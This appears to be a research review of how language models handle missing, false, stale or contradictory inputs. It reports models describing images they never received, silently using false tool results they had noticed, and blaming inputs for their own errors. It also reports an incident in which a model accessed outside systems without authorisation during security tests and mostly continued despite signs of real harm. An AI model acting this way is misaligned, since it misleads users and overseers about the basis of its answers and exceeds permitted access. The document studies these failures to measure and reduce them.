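Tests that delete a fact leave the model with nothing to calculate. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested what happens when an unsupported statement supplies the missing fact. One school maths problem involved 14 items but gave no price. When the question mentioned that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that it had no financial information. When the question instead mentioned that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without remarking that the price had not been in the problem.

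Both statements appeared only in the question and had no support in the problem. The price was usable, but the birthplace wasn't. The table shows results for 150 problems of each kind in which the added statement concerned a person from the problem. A reply could both flag the question as unanswerable and give an answer.

| Model | Flagged, unusable statement | Flagged, usable statement | Answered, unusable statement | Answered, usable statement |
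|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

A usable statement reduced flags by 12 to 30 percentage points. The reduction was smaller in the larger model of each family, although all four were small for October 2026, when the paper appeared. Results were similar when the statement concerned someone not in the problem. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since the models still flagged about half or more of the usable statements.

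A more serious limit, as Madiraju points out, is that nothing told the models to reject facts that appeared only in the question, so answering $42 can be ordinary conditional reasoning. If a doctor asks for a dose "given that his creatinine is 1.0", the doctor may have the result on paper. Calculating the dose is then helpful, though the model should still mention that the value isn't in the record. The same sentence in a retrieved document or a message from another program deserves more suspicion. A fair test would tell the model to use only facts from the record, which Madiraju leaves to future work.

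One of his smaller experiments avoids the problem. He gave Gemma 4 E2B a partly worked solution and either deleted a number from the middle or replaced it with a wrong one. The wrong number contradicted the original problem, so accepting it was a mistake. The model reached the right final answer 77.5% of the time after a deletion but 22.5% after a replacement, and it flagged the wrong number in 34% of all replacements. This is better evidence of a failure to notice, although it comes from one small model.

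Other results fit the same explanation. On the *Ask, Condition or Abstain* benchmark, several models did better when a number was missing or a relation was too vague to calculate with than when the damage narrowed a condition or altered a qualifier. A missing number stops the calculation, while a rule with a narrowed condition still looks usable. In the tool tests by Sethi and colleagues, models also replied dishonestly more often when the tool returned something in place of the missing value than when its output was visibly empty.

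Telling the model to check each question first didn't help in Madiraju's one attempt. He asked Gemma 4 E2B to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Its accuracy on sound questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

### Omissions that leave nothing to see

Madiraju also had models judge finished solutions, asking whether the answer followed. They accepted 78% to 99% of solutions from which he had deleted a required step. The largest judge, Gemma 4 26B, rejected 29% of solutions containing an invented fact, but only 5% of those with a step missing. Some of this leniency is reasonable, because a reader can often infer the missing step and the answer may still follow. But judges that miss omissions would grade another model's work poorly.

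*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed that ambiguity by giving models both the original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, then asking them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The benchmark scored the lists with F1.

The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70%, GPT-4.1 49% and GPT-4o 42%. No model scored above 40% on the code, where a missing line is least likely to disrupt a rhythm or sequence. The prompt asked directly what was missing, so a tendency to leave detected omissions unmentioned can't explain these scores.

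Additions were much easier to find. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of deleting lines, three of the models found them with an F1 of about 99.5%. The same models had scored between 30% and 74% on deletions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens in its input. A model can attend to a strange line but not to a deleted one, which leaves no tokens behind. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" at each gap. Average scores rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. The models still had to find and copy the right lines, which may be why the scores stayed well below 100%.

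The test is artificial, because a doctor seldom has a complete copy of the record to compare with the incomplete one, and a short program could do the comparison perfectly. But real records could easily include a similar marker, such as "creatinine: not recorded", instead of leaving the line out. This would make the gap easier to find, although Kobayashi and colleagues' hospital tests suggest that models won't always draw the right conclusion from it.

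### Results on newer models

Most of the studies above used models that are small or more than a year old. Tests of newer models show large differences between developers. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports results from BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions, depending on the model.

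Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%, the open model Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%. Allowing more reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made several families of models worse. Arena takes the differences between models as a sign that developers can train this ability, which seems likely, because greater size and longer reasoning don't explain those differences. However, every question in the set is nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges.

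Anthropic's own tests from April 2026 give less extreme results. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's published figures, Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises honestly in 80% of cases, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Small models still matter because they run on phones and in other places without a connection to a larger model. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested one small model on 110 questions with false premises, some of them about things that don't exist. The model invented answers to 69% of them, 43 to 62 percentage points more than three comparable models. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 sound questions, and its confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of accuracy. Its failure to point out false premises could come from a strong tendency to answer or from not noticing them, and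 scores based on replies alone can't distinguish between these causes.

The same limit applies to *RPCBench* (2026), a test of faulty requests for recommendations that covers newer models such as GPT-5.5. It scores whether a reply shows that the model detected the flawed premise separately from how well the reply handles it. A model that noticed the problem but didn't mention it therefore gets the same detection score as one that missed it. None of the results here covers the strongest models of late 2026, and none includes probes. Probes need access to a model's activations, which researchers outside the companies don't have for closed models.

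### What would settle the dispute

A decisive test could compare four versions of a patient's record. Three would be the versions already suggested for trained models, which are the complete record, one without the creatinine and one without the phone number. The fourth would contain a usable but false statement, such as a note giving the creatinine as 1.0 when the laboratory report gives 2.0. The prompt would include an instruction to rely on the laboratory report, so that using the note's value couldn't be mistaken for reasoning on the assumption that the note is correct.

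For each version, researchers would record whether the model flagged the fault unprompted and how it scored the input when asked outright. They would also train a probe on other kinds of fault, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising one kind of damage. The complete record and the one without a phone number would measure false flags. If the model seldom flags the fault unprompted, the other two measurements indicate why:

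| Score when asked outright | Probe | Likely failure | Promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates faulty from sound | Separates them too | The model notices but stays silent | A better threshold, a status line or a reward for reporting |
| Does not separate them | Separates them | The information doesn't reach the output | Further training, or a probe that runs beside the model |
| Does not separate them | Does not separate them | The model probably doesn't notice | Checks outside the model, or training that teaches detection |

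A probe may find a difference that the model can't use, so researchers would also need to test this by changing the activations along the direction the probe found. If the model then flags the missing creatinine but still accepts the complete record, it had usable information and was only failing to report it. If it flags both, the change has made the model more cautious but no better at telling the records apart, as Wagner's prompt did.

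Adding more reasoning would help to separate faults a model notices while reading from faults it works out later. A model may have no trace of a fault when it finishes reading the question and discover it ten steps later, so probing only at the end of the question could lead to the wrong conclusion that it will never notice. Liu and colleagues' probe became steadily more accurate as the reasoning went on. For the strongest closed models, only the developers and outsiders they give access to can run the parts of this test that need activations.

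## Whether stale and contradictory sources can be recognised

A model can still finish a calculation with a stale creatinine value, unlike with a missing one. The laboratory report looks the same after the result becomes too old to rely on. A withdrawn guideline poses the same problem, because its text includes no notice that a newer one has replaced it.

Contradictory sources are easier to spot than stale ones because both values are in the input. But either value is enough to calculate a dose, so a model that checks only whether it has a creatinine result will find one and calculate the dose.

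### Three comparisons

A model can look for stale or contradictory sources by comparing one source with another, a source with what it learned in training, or a source's date with today's. The table applies each comparison to the case of the 80-year-old who needs enoxaparin.

| Comparison | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source with source | Two laboratories report 1.0 and 2.0 for the same week | Which laboratory is right, or an error that both share |
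| Source with memory | A retrieved guideline gives a different dosing threshold from the one the model learned | An error in a private fact, such as this patient's creatinine |
| Date with today | The creatinine result is 14 months old | Whether his kidneys have changed since |

Even for public facts, a model can't always rely on its memory to judge whether a document is stale, because its memory also goes out of date. This is largely why developers add search. When a document and the model's memory disagree, the document may be newer and right or older and wrong, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

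### Old passages beside new ones

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a program to find sentences that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting with June and July 2024. A small language model discarded edits that didn't change a fact. From the old and new versions of each remaining sentence, a larger model wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one. This produced 96,124 questions. They also built a search engine that held both current and earlier versions of the articles.

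Ordinary search did not favour the current versions. The top five results included the current answer for 87% of questions and an outdated answer for 88%. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) illustrates why with a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour recent documents, the share of questions with an outdated answer in the top five fell to 50%, but the share with a current answer also fell, to 70%.

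They then gave models one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant ones, both with and without an added outdated passage. The prompt included today's date and the date of each passage, with an instruction to prefer the most current information. Each cell shows the percentage of right answers, then wrong ones. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage, sorted by relevance | Outdated passage, newest first | Outdated passage, oldest first |
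|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 / 4 | 81 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 74 / 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 / 5 | 69 / 19 | 69 / 24 | 64 / 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77 / 4 | 54 / 20 | 41 / 36 | 62 / 13 |

Llama 70B did best with the newest passage first and Qwen with the oldest first, although the passages and dates were the same. The models, all from 2024, were evidently influenced by position as well as dates. Recognising the old passage as outdated didn't always help. When Llama 70B did so but failed to recognise the current passage as current, it answered wrongly 36% of the time, compared with 4% when it judged both correctly.

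Private facts are harder still, because the model can't use its memory to choose between conflicting documents. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, invented facts about companies and wrote documents containing the current figure, an older figure, a false figure or no answer. The older documents read as if they were current, so only the date showed they were stale. Qwen3.5 9B answered 18% of the questions correctly with five documents and 11% with ten. Giving more weight to documents that the model rated as sufficient raised the five-document score to only 21%. The scores don't separate errors caused by old documents from those caused by false ones.

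Models are much better at recognising contradictions when a program makes them look for them. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash check a claim against each document separately. The model found 90% of the real conflicts and reported a conflict in only 2% of the cases without one. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 mini and two other models 100 questions on which the sources disagreed. For about half the claims in their answers, one document supported the claim and another contradicted it. Acknowledging both sides would have avoided this, but instructing the models to give a balanced answer hardly changed the result.

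### When an old document replaces a right answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. They first asked the model each question without any documents and kept those it answered correctly. They then supplied one passage containing the outdated advice, drawn from a dated official source.

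Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5 7B lost 37% when the passage had a plain heading with its year and no instruction to follow it. The losses rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the passage if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. The higher figures partly measure instruction-following, so the lower ones are better evidence of misplaced trust. Greater knowledge did not clearly reduce the losses, since GPT-5.5 lost 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

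Any answer that the judge didn't classify as current counted as a loss. A reply that reported the disagreement without resolving it could therefore count as a loss, even though a doctor would find it useful.

The researchers also tested whether models use dates. In 50 cases where official sources showed when the old advice stopped applying, they kept the document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. The model should give the old answer for dates before the change and the new answer for dates after it. The table shows how many times out of 50 the two largest models switched correctly.

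| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 47 | 50 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can use information about validity but don't reliably infer it from dates. That is fair, but the dates-only prompt didn't include whether the advice had changed between a 2015 guideline and a 2026 question, so a model could know that only from memory. Once the prompt included the expiry date, the model only had to compare two dates.

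Their measurements inside the models fit this explanation. In the two smaller models, the outdated document barely changed the preference for the current answer in the early layers, but weakened it considerably in the later ones. In the two large models, the researchers copied the activations at the position of today's date from a prompt in which the advice still applied into one in which it had expired. This moved the preference back towards the old answer by as much as changing the date itself. Some of the effect passed through parts of the attention mechanism that also compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare things rather than a separate mechanism for expired evidence. This evidence comes from 20 cases per model, chosen because the model switched answers as expected.

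Attempts to restore the right answer by changing activations mostly failed. Shifting Qwen 7B's activations towards current answers corrected at most two of 14 medical answers, no better than random shifts. Ranking search results by date as well as relevance worked better, reducing losses by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

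Asking for a verdict on each document brought back false flags. Llama 8B labelled all 87 pieces of outdated medical advice as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Even with equal numbers of outdated and current pieces, 31% of its flags would be false.

### Using memory to catch false evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing and false evidence on the same questions. In the missing-evidence version, none of the five passages contained the answer. In the false-evidence version, a program had replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same kind, for example changing the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. Setiawan instructed three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information.

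The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 42% on average when it was false. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted error. Telling them to reason about whether the evidence was sufficient lowered the average only to 38%.

Setiawan then had the models also answer from memory, and abstain if a confident answer from memory disagreed with the one from the passages. This reduced answers based on false evidence to 13%, but when all the passages were sound, the models withheld half of the answers they had previously got right. Using a separate model to check whether the passages contradicted the remembered answer helped about as much, and withheld only 31% of those right answers. This check failed when the first model's memory contained the same error as the passage.

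The models could answer only 12% of these questions correctly from memory, so for most of the false passages they had nothing reliable to compare the planted answer with. A careful person with the same knowledge might have believed it too. The experiment is good evidence that telling models to check whether they have sufficient information doesn't protect them against false evidence, but it is weaker evidence that they overlooked something they could have detected.

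### Doubts about tools that users never see

When a tool reports an error, a model can pass that on. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested the harder case in which a tool appears to work but returns false content. They gave 14 models a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code, then altered the results. The false search results named a plausible wrong answer, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz for a question about Germany's current chancellor.

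| Tool | Model used the false content | Model used it on questions it could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, used the false content about half the time in a smaller search test.

Preferring a search result to memory is often sensible when facts change quickly, but it is harder to defend for facts that never change. Even for unchanging facts, false search results led the models to replace more than half of their correct answers. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after seeing altered search results.

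When models used false content from search or code, they warned the user in only 4.2% of their final answers, though some had clearly noticed a problem. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning, usually along with the correct value, in 88% and 96% of the code tasks where they went on to use the false result. GPT-5.4 mini mentioned a conflict in 4% of such tasks, but only summaries of its reasoning were available, and these may leave doubts out.

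They tried three additional instructions with six of the models. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Instruction | Search: right with sound results | Search: used false content | Code: used false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 75.4 | 40.2 |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 90.9 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Check conflicts with more tool calls | 94.2 | 70.0 | 30.4 |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3 | 72.0 | 38.6 |

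Checking with more tool calls gave the best balance, but the models still used false search results 70% of the time. Training models to prefer replies that resisted false results reduced the use of those results by at most 4.7 points.

Probes on the models' activations distinguished true from altered code results with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in the three models tested. Shifting activations along the direction the probes identified usually made models less likely to use altered results, but it didn't reliably lead them to the right answer. At the strongest setting, it also made them less accurate when the results were true.

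### A false statement in the instructions

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that most concerned the company, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

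Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. In July, the company had said the incidents happened because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion.

The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but discounted it when it had a false instruction and an unfinished task. A second copy that sees the tool results without the task might report a problem that the first copy doesn't. But detection alone may not be enough. When Anthropic made it clearer that the system was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

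### Whether dates and source labels are enough

In HoH, nearly every misleading document is older than the correct one, so a model can succeed by always choosing the newest. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* and test what happens when the shortcut fails. They gave models 144 questions with fixed sets of documents. The table shows GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy.

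| Documents supplied with the correct ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated documents | 64.6% |
| Outdated documents and others, often newer, that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same kinds, plus old news with new dates and invented claims, with web addresses shown | 43.1% |
| The same documents with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

One question is about the record for most Album of the Year wins. A recent page about the artist with the most wins looks like an update, but the record also includes people who aren't artists. A model that picks the newest page gets the wrong answer even though every date is correct.

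The models relied heavily on documents' dates and web addresses. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and deliberately false documents lowered it by 23.6 points. Some of this reliance is reasonable. If two documents disagree and nothing in their text settles the matter, the date and source may be the only grounds for choosing between them, and swapping these would mislead a human reader too.

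Having a model judge each document's relevance and reliability before answering raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when web addresses were visible. The same step lowered GLM-4.7 Flash's accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%, so it can reduce accuracy if the judging model is poor.

Reliability labels had a much smaller effect in the tool tests by Yang and colleagues. Marking a false search result as "low" reliability reduced its use from 75.4% to 70.3%. The source's name made almost no difference, with false results used 72.4% of the time when attributed to Wikipedia and 71.1% when attributed to X. In that test, the label was usually the only reason to doubt a fluent answer, whereas Hu and colleagues' models could turn to other documents.

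Another approach is to record validity outside the model. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a commercial system in which ordinary code retires a stored fact when a newer statement contradicts it. Yadav, who works for the company behind the system, reports that it reduced the use of outdated facts from 15–40% to about zero. The rule suits facts that have one current value and a trustworthy source. But in a hospital, it could retire a correct creatinine of 2.0 because a clerk entered 1.0 by mistake the next day.

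Dates and labels therefore move much of the problem from the model to whoever maintains the records. This is often better, because the publisher of a guideline knows when it withdrew the advice, and a hospital can decide how long a creatinine result remains valid. Large models apply such limits well when the prompt states them. But nobody maintains these dates and labels for most web pages, and a false date can be worse than no date.

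### A test with misleading dates

To find out whether models check validity or just read labels, researchers could put four items in otherwise complete patient records.

| Item | Date shown | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine from 14 months ago | Correct | Flag the result as old |
| Blood group from ten years ago | Correct | Accept it, because blood groups rarely change |
| Last year's creatinine copied into today's note, with the original report on file | Too recent | Flag the copy and give the original date |
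| This week's creatinine with last year's date, and a laboratory log showing when the sample arrived | Too old | Flag the date and use the value |

Half the records would also state how long each kind of result remains valid. If a model flags the old creatinine and accepts the blood group only when the record includes this information, it lacked the information, and adding it to records solves the problem. If the model still misses the copied creatinine or rejects this week's result, it is relying on the date without checking it against the rest of the record. The hospital would then have to ensure that every date is correct.

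The researchers should also present the copied and misdated results again without the original report or the laboratory log. No model could detect the false date without those documents, so a model that flags it is guessing.

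## Whether a flag states the true cause

A model can raise a flag for the wrong reason. Suppose the 80-year-old's record is complete, with a recent creatinine of 2.0, but the model hasn't learned the clearance below which the enoxaparin dose should be reduced. If it replies that it can't give a dose because the creatinine result is out of date, the doctor orders an unnecessary blood test, and nobody finds out that the model lacks the dosing rule. The same reply would be correct if the result really were out of date.

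### Three conditions for an honest flag

An honest flag, in the strict sense used here, meets three conditions:

1. The fault it names exists.
2. That fault is what prevented a good answer.
3. The model did not pretend to have had the input, meaning that nothing in its reply describes material it never received.

The flag above fails the first condition. A flag can also name a real gap and still fail the second. If the record omits the patient's sex and gives a creatinine of 1.0, the dose is the same for a man and a woman, so a flag that cites the missing sex does not state the true cause. A model fails the third condition if it reports that the creatinine is missing but adds that the patient's kidney tests look reassuring.

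A flag can state the wrong cause by mistake. A model that overlooks a creatinine value in a long record and reports it missing has made an error, but it has misreported only if it had information that contradicted what it wrote.

### The repair test

A reader can check the first condition against the record. The second needs an experiment, which has two halves:

- Supply the item that the flag names, and ask again. If its absence was the cause, the answer should become right.
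- Remove a sound item that the answer depends on, and ask again. A flag should appear, and it should name that item.

The second half detects a model that flags creatinine by default. Such a model would appear to identify the cause whenever researchers removed the creatinine value, but it would still flag creatinine when they removed the patient's weight.

The first half also works on false flags. If a model reports that a creatinine value is missing when it is in the record, researchers can repeat the value beside the question.

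| Reply after researchers repeat the value | Likely reason for the false flag |
|---|---|
| The right dose | The model overlooked the value |
| A wrong dose | The model can't do the task, for example because it doesn't know the dosing rule |
| The same flag again | The flag doesn't depend on the record |

A model can answer the same record differently each time, so each version of the record needs several runs, including the control that adds an irrelevant item such as the phone number. If a record is missing two items, such as creatinine and weight, a flag that names creatinine is right even though supplying it won't produce a dose. Once creatinine is supplied, the model should flag the weight instead.

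GRIL's training carries out only part of this test, because it supplies the missing sentence whatever the model asked for.

### Two models with the same precision

The usual way to score flags is precision, the share of flags that fall on faulty inputs. Precision can't measure whether a model attributes its own errors to the input.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests have a faulty input, and that two models, if forced to answer, would each get 90 of the 900 sound requests wrong. Each model flags 80 of the faulty requests and 45 of the sound ones, so both have a precision of 80 / 125, or 64%. The first model's 45 false flags are all on requests it would have got wrong, while the second model's are spread at random over the sound requests.

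| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 64% | 64% |
| Faulty inputs flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Sound inputs flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Own errors blamed on the input | 45 of 90 (50%) | about 4 or 5 of 90 (5%) |
| Flags on sound requests it would have got right | 0 of 810 | about 40 of 810 (5%) |
| Wrong answers among those given on sound inputs | 45 of 855 (5%) | about 86 of 855 (10%) |

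The last row makes the first model look better because that model's false flags withhold answers that would have been wrong. A test that scores only the answers given will therefore favour it. The 45 false flags were good decisions to abstain, but they gave the wrong reason, so staff look for 45 faults that don't exist and a weakness in the model looks like a problem with the hospital's data. A training reward that gave some credit for any flag and none for a wrong answer would push a model toward false flags like these.

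To tell the two models apart, researchers have to run each sound request twice, once with flags allowed and once with an answer required. They can then compare how often the model falsely flags requests it gets wrong in the second run with how often it falsely flags those it gets right. The rates are 50% and 0% for the first model, and 5% on both for the second.

A gap between the two rates doesn't prove that the model is making excuses, because a long and badly organised record could cause both wrong answers and overlooked values. Repeating the value beside the question would also help distinguish these explanations. If most of the 45 answers then became right, the model had been overlooking values in the record.

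### Describing images that were never attached

The clearest tests of pretending use images, because researchers can remove an image completely and see whether the model still describes it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls a reply a "mirage" if it describes an absent image without any sign of doubt.

The 200 questions in their test set, Phantom-0, span 20 categories and include what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers attached no images and gave no hint that any were missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included extra instructions of the kind that evaluators often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

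The invented content was often alarming. For each of five kinds of medical image, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose an image that was not there. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore produce an urgent diagnosis.

A correct answer with a convincing description is weak evidence that a model had the image. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the images were missing. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

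The researchers then compared these mirages with open guessing. In guessing mode, they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. In mirage mode, they asked the same question without that notice. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guessing mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a test of 30 academic subjects, it did better in mirage mode in 23 subjects and in guessing mode in five.

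Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present, and picks up hidden patterns in the questions. That is possible, but they accept that it is an inference, and an instruction to guess might also just make a model try less hard. Either way, the result is bad for honesty. If a model scores higher by proceeding as though it had the image than by acknowledging that it is guessing, developers who select models by benchmark scores will favour models that don't acknowledge their guesses.

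Their remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This removed about three-quarters of each benchmark. On MicroVQA, a test on microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. Part of that fall comes from the filter, because it keeps only questions on which the model's guess from the text was wrong. The new score is useful for comparing the models, as the researchers intend, but it understates how well each one reads images.

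### Two possible kinds of mirage

A model may also ignore an image that is present, and its reply would look the same. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models with 2 and 32 billion parameters. They reworded each question four times and compared the replies with and without the image. If the two replies were nearly identical, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the reply without the image was that the model couldn't see one, they labelled the reply with the image "sound". They then paired wordings of the same question that had received different labels.

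Probes trained on these pairs identified mirage-like replies with 57% to 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the replies was 45% to 67% accurate. Probes trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 71% to 97%, but their task may have been easier because the labels also came from comparing the two conditions.

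Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirages. In one, the model's activations represent visual content that isn't there. In the other, the model works out the answer from the wording and ignores the image. If they are right, the first is closer to an honest error about the input, while the second misreports the basis of the answer whenever the model cites visual details. But they offer this as a hypothesis. Their labels are rough, and they haven't tested whether changing the activations changes the replies.

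### OpenAI's missing-input tests

Developers have run similar tests on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. One of its tests removes every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Another makes each call to a web browser fail, and a third sets impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later for GPT-5.2, gives results for similar tests. The table shows the share of replies OpenAI counted as deceptive.

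| Test | o3 → GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% → 9% | 34% → 54% |
| Missing image, with a strict answer format | not reported | 34% → 89% |
| Broken browser | 61% → 11% | 9% → 9% |
| Coding | 47% → 17% | 18% → 26% |

Much of GPT-5's improvement probably comes from training on tasks that closely resemble the tests. OpenAI gave the model tasks with disabled tools or important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, the share that the model declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

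The later rise shows how easily the habit can weaken. OpenAI found that some prompts in the missing-image test required a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 put this instruction ahead of abstaining. GPT-5.1 did equally well with strict and lenient formats. The format requirement explains only part of the rise, because GPT-5.2 was 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 even when the format allowed an objection.

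It is also unclear whether giving an integer under such an instruction counts as deception. The model may have noticed that the image was missing and had no permitted way to report it, or it may not have noticed. The test counts attempted answers, so it can't distinguish these cases. A hospital form that accepts only a number in the dose field would create the same problem, which a code for "cannot be determined" could avoid.

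OpenAI came closer to measuring misreporting in real conversations by using automated monitors that read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. The monitors classified 7.7% of GPT-5.1's replies as deceptive, compared with 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 did better in ordinary use but worse with missing images, which is a good reason to test missing inputs separately.

OpenAI's system cards from 2026 also estimate deception from conversations that resemble ordinary use. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness on health questions: GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information might be missing. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 may invent facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that some of these cases are false alarms that arose because personal details had been removed from the conversations.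 A true statement can look invented when its source is deleted, so tests of honesty need the exact input that the model received.

### A blank image and the wrong image

OpenAI's missing-image test and Phantom-0 only grade replies to questions asked without their images, so a model that always reported a missing image would get a perfect score. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, correct this by pairing each question with four different images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and a wrong one of a different kind. For a question about a chest X-ray, the wrong image of the same kind might be another patient's chest X-ray, and the wrong image of a different kind might be a photograph of a shop sign.

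They argue that ordinary training gives models little reason to use images when the wording predicts the answer. In terms of entropy, the average penalty for ignoring the image is

extra loss = H(answer, given the question) − H(answer, given the question and the image)

Suppose that 90% of the training questions about fractures have the answer "yes", and that the image always shows the answer. Ignoring the image then adds only 0.47 bits per question to the model's loss, or 0.08 bits if 99% of the answers are "yes". Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them.

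The TIDE training method first teaches a model to match questions with the right images. It then trains the model to answer when the image is right, and otherwise to report that the image is blank or that it doesn't show what the question is about. The model therefore practises naming the fault as well as declining to answer.

A judge model scored each reply against a description of the image the tested model had received. Across ten base models, some trained more than once, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training on blank and wrong images produced the gain, while training on general examples of refusal did not. On a separate benchmark, mirages fell from 38% to 5%, and accuracy with the right image stayed within one point.

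Mirages on blank images disappeared, so most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind. People found these hard too, with two reviewers disagreeing on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with blank images. A misfiled X-ray is therefore a much harder test than a failed upload, and probably more dangerous, because nothing in the reply would look odd.

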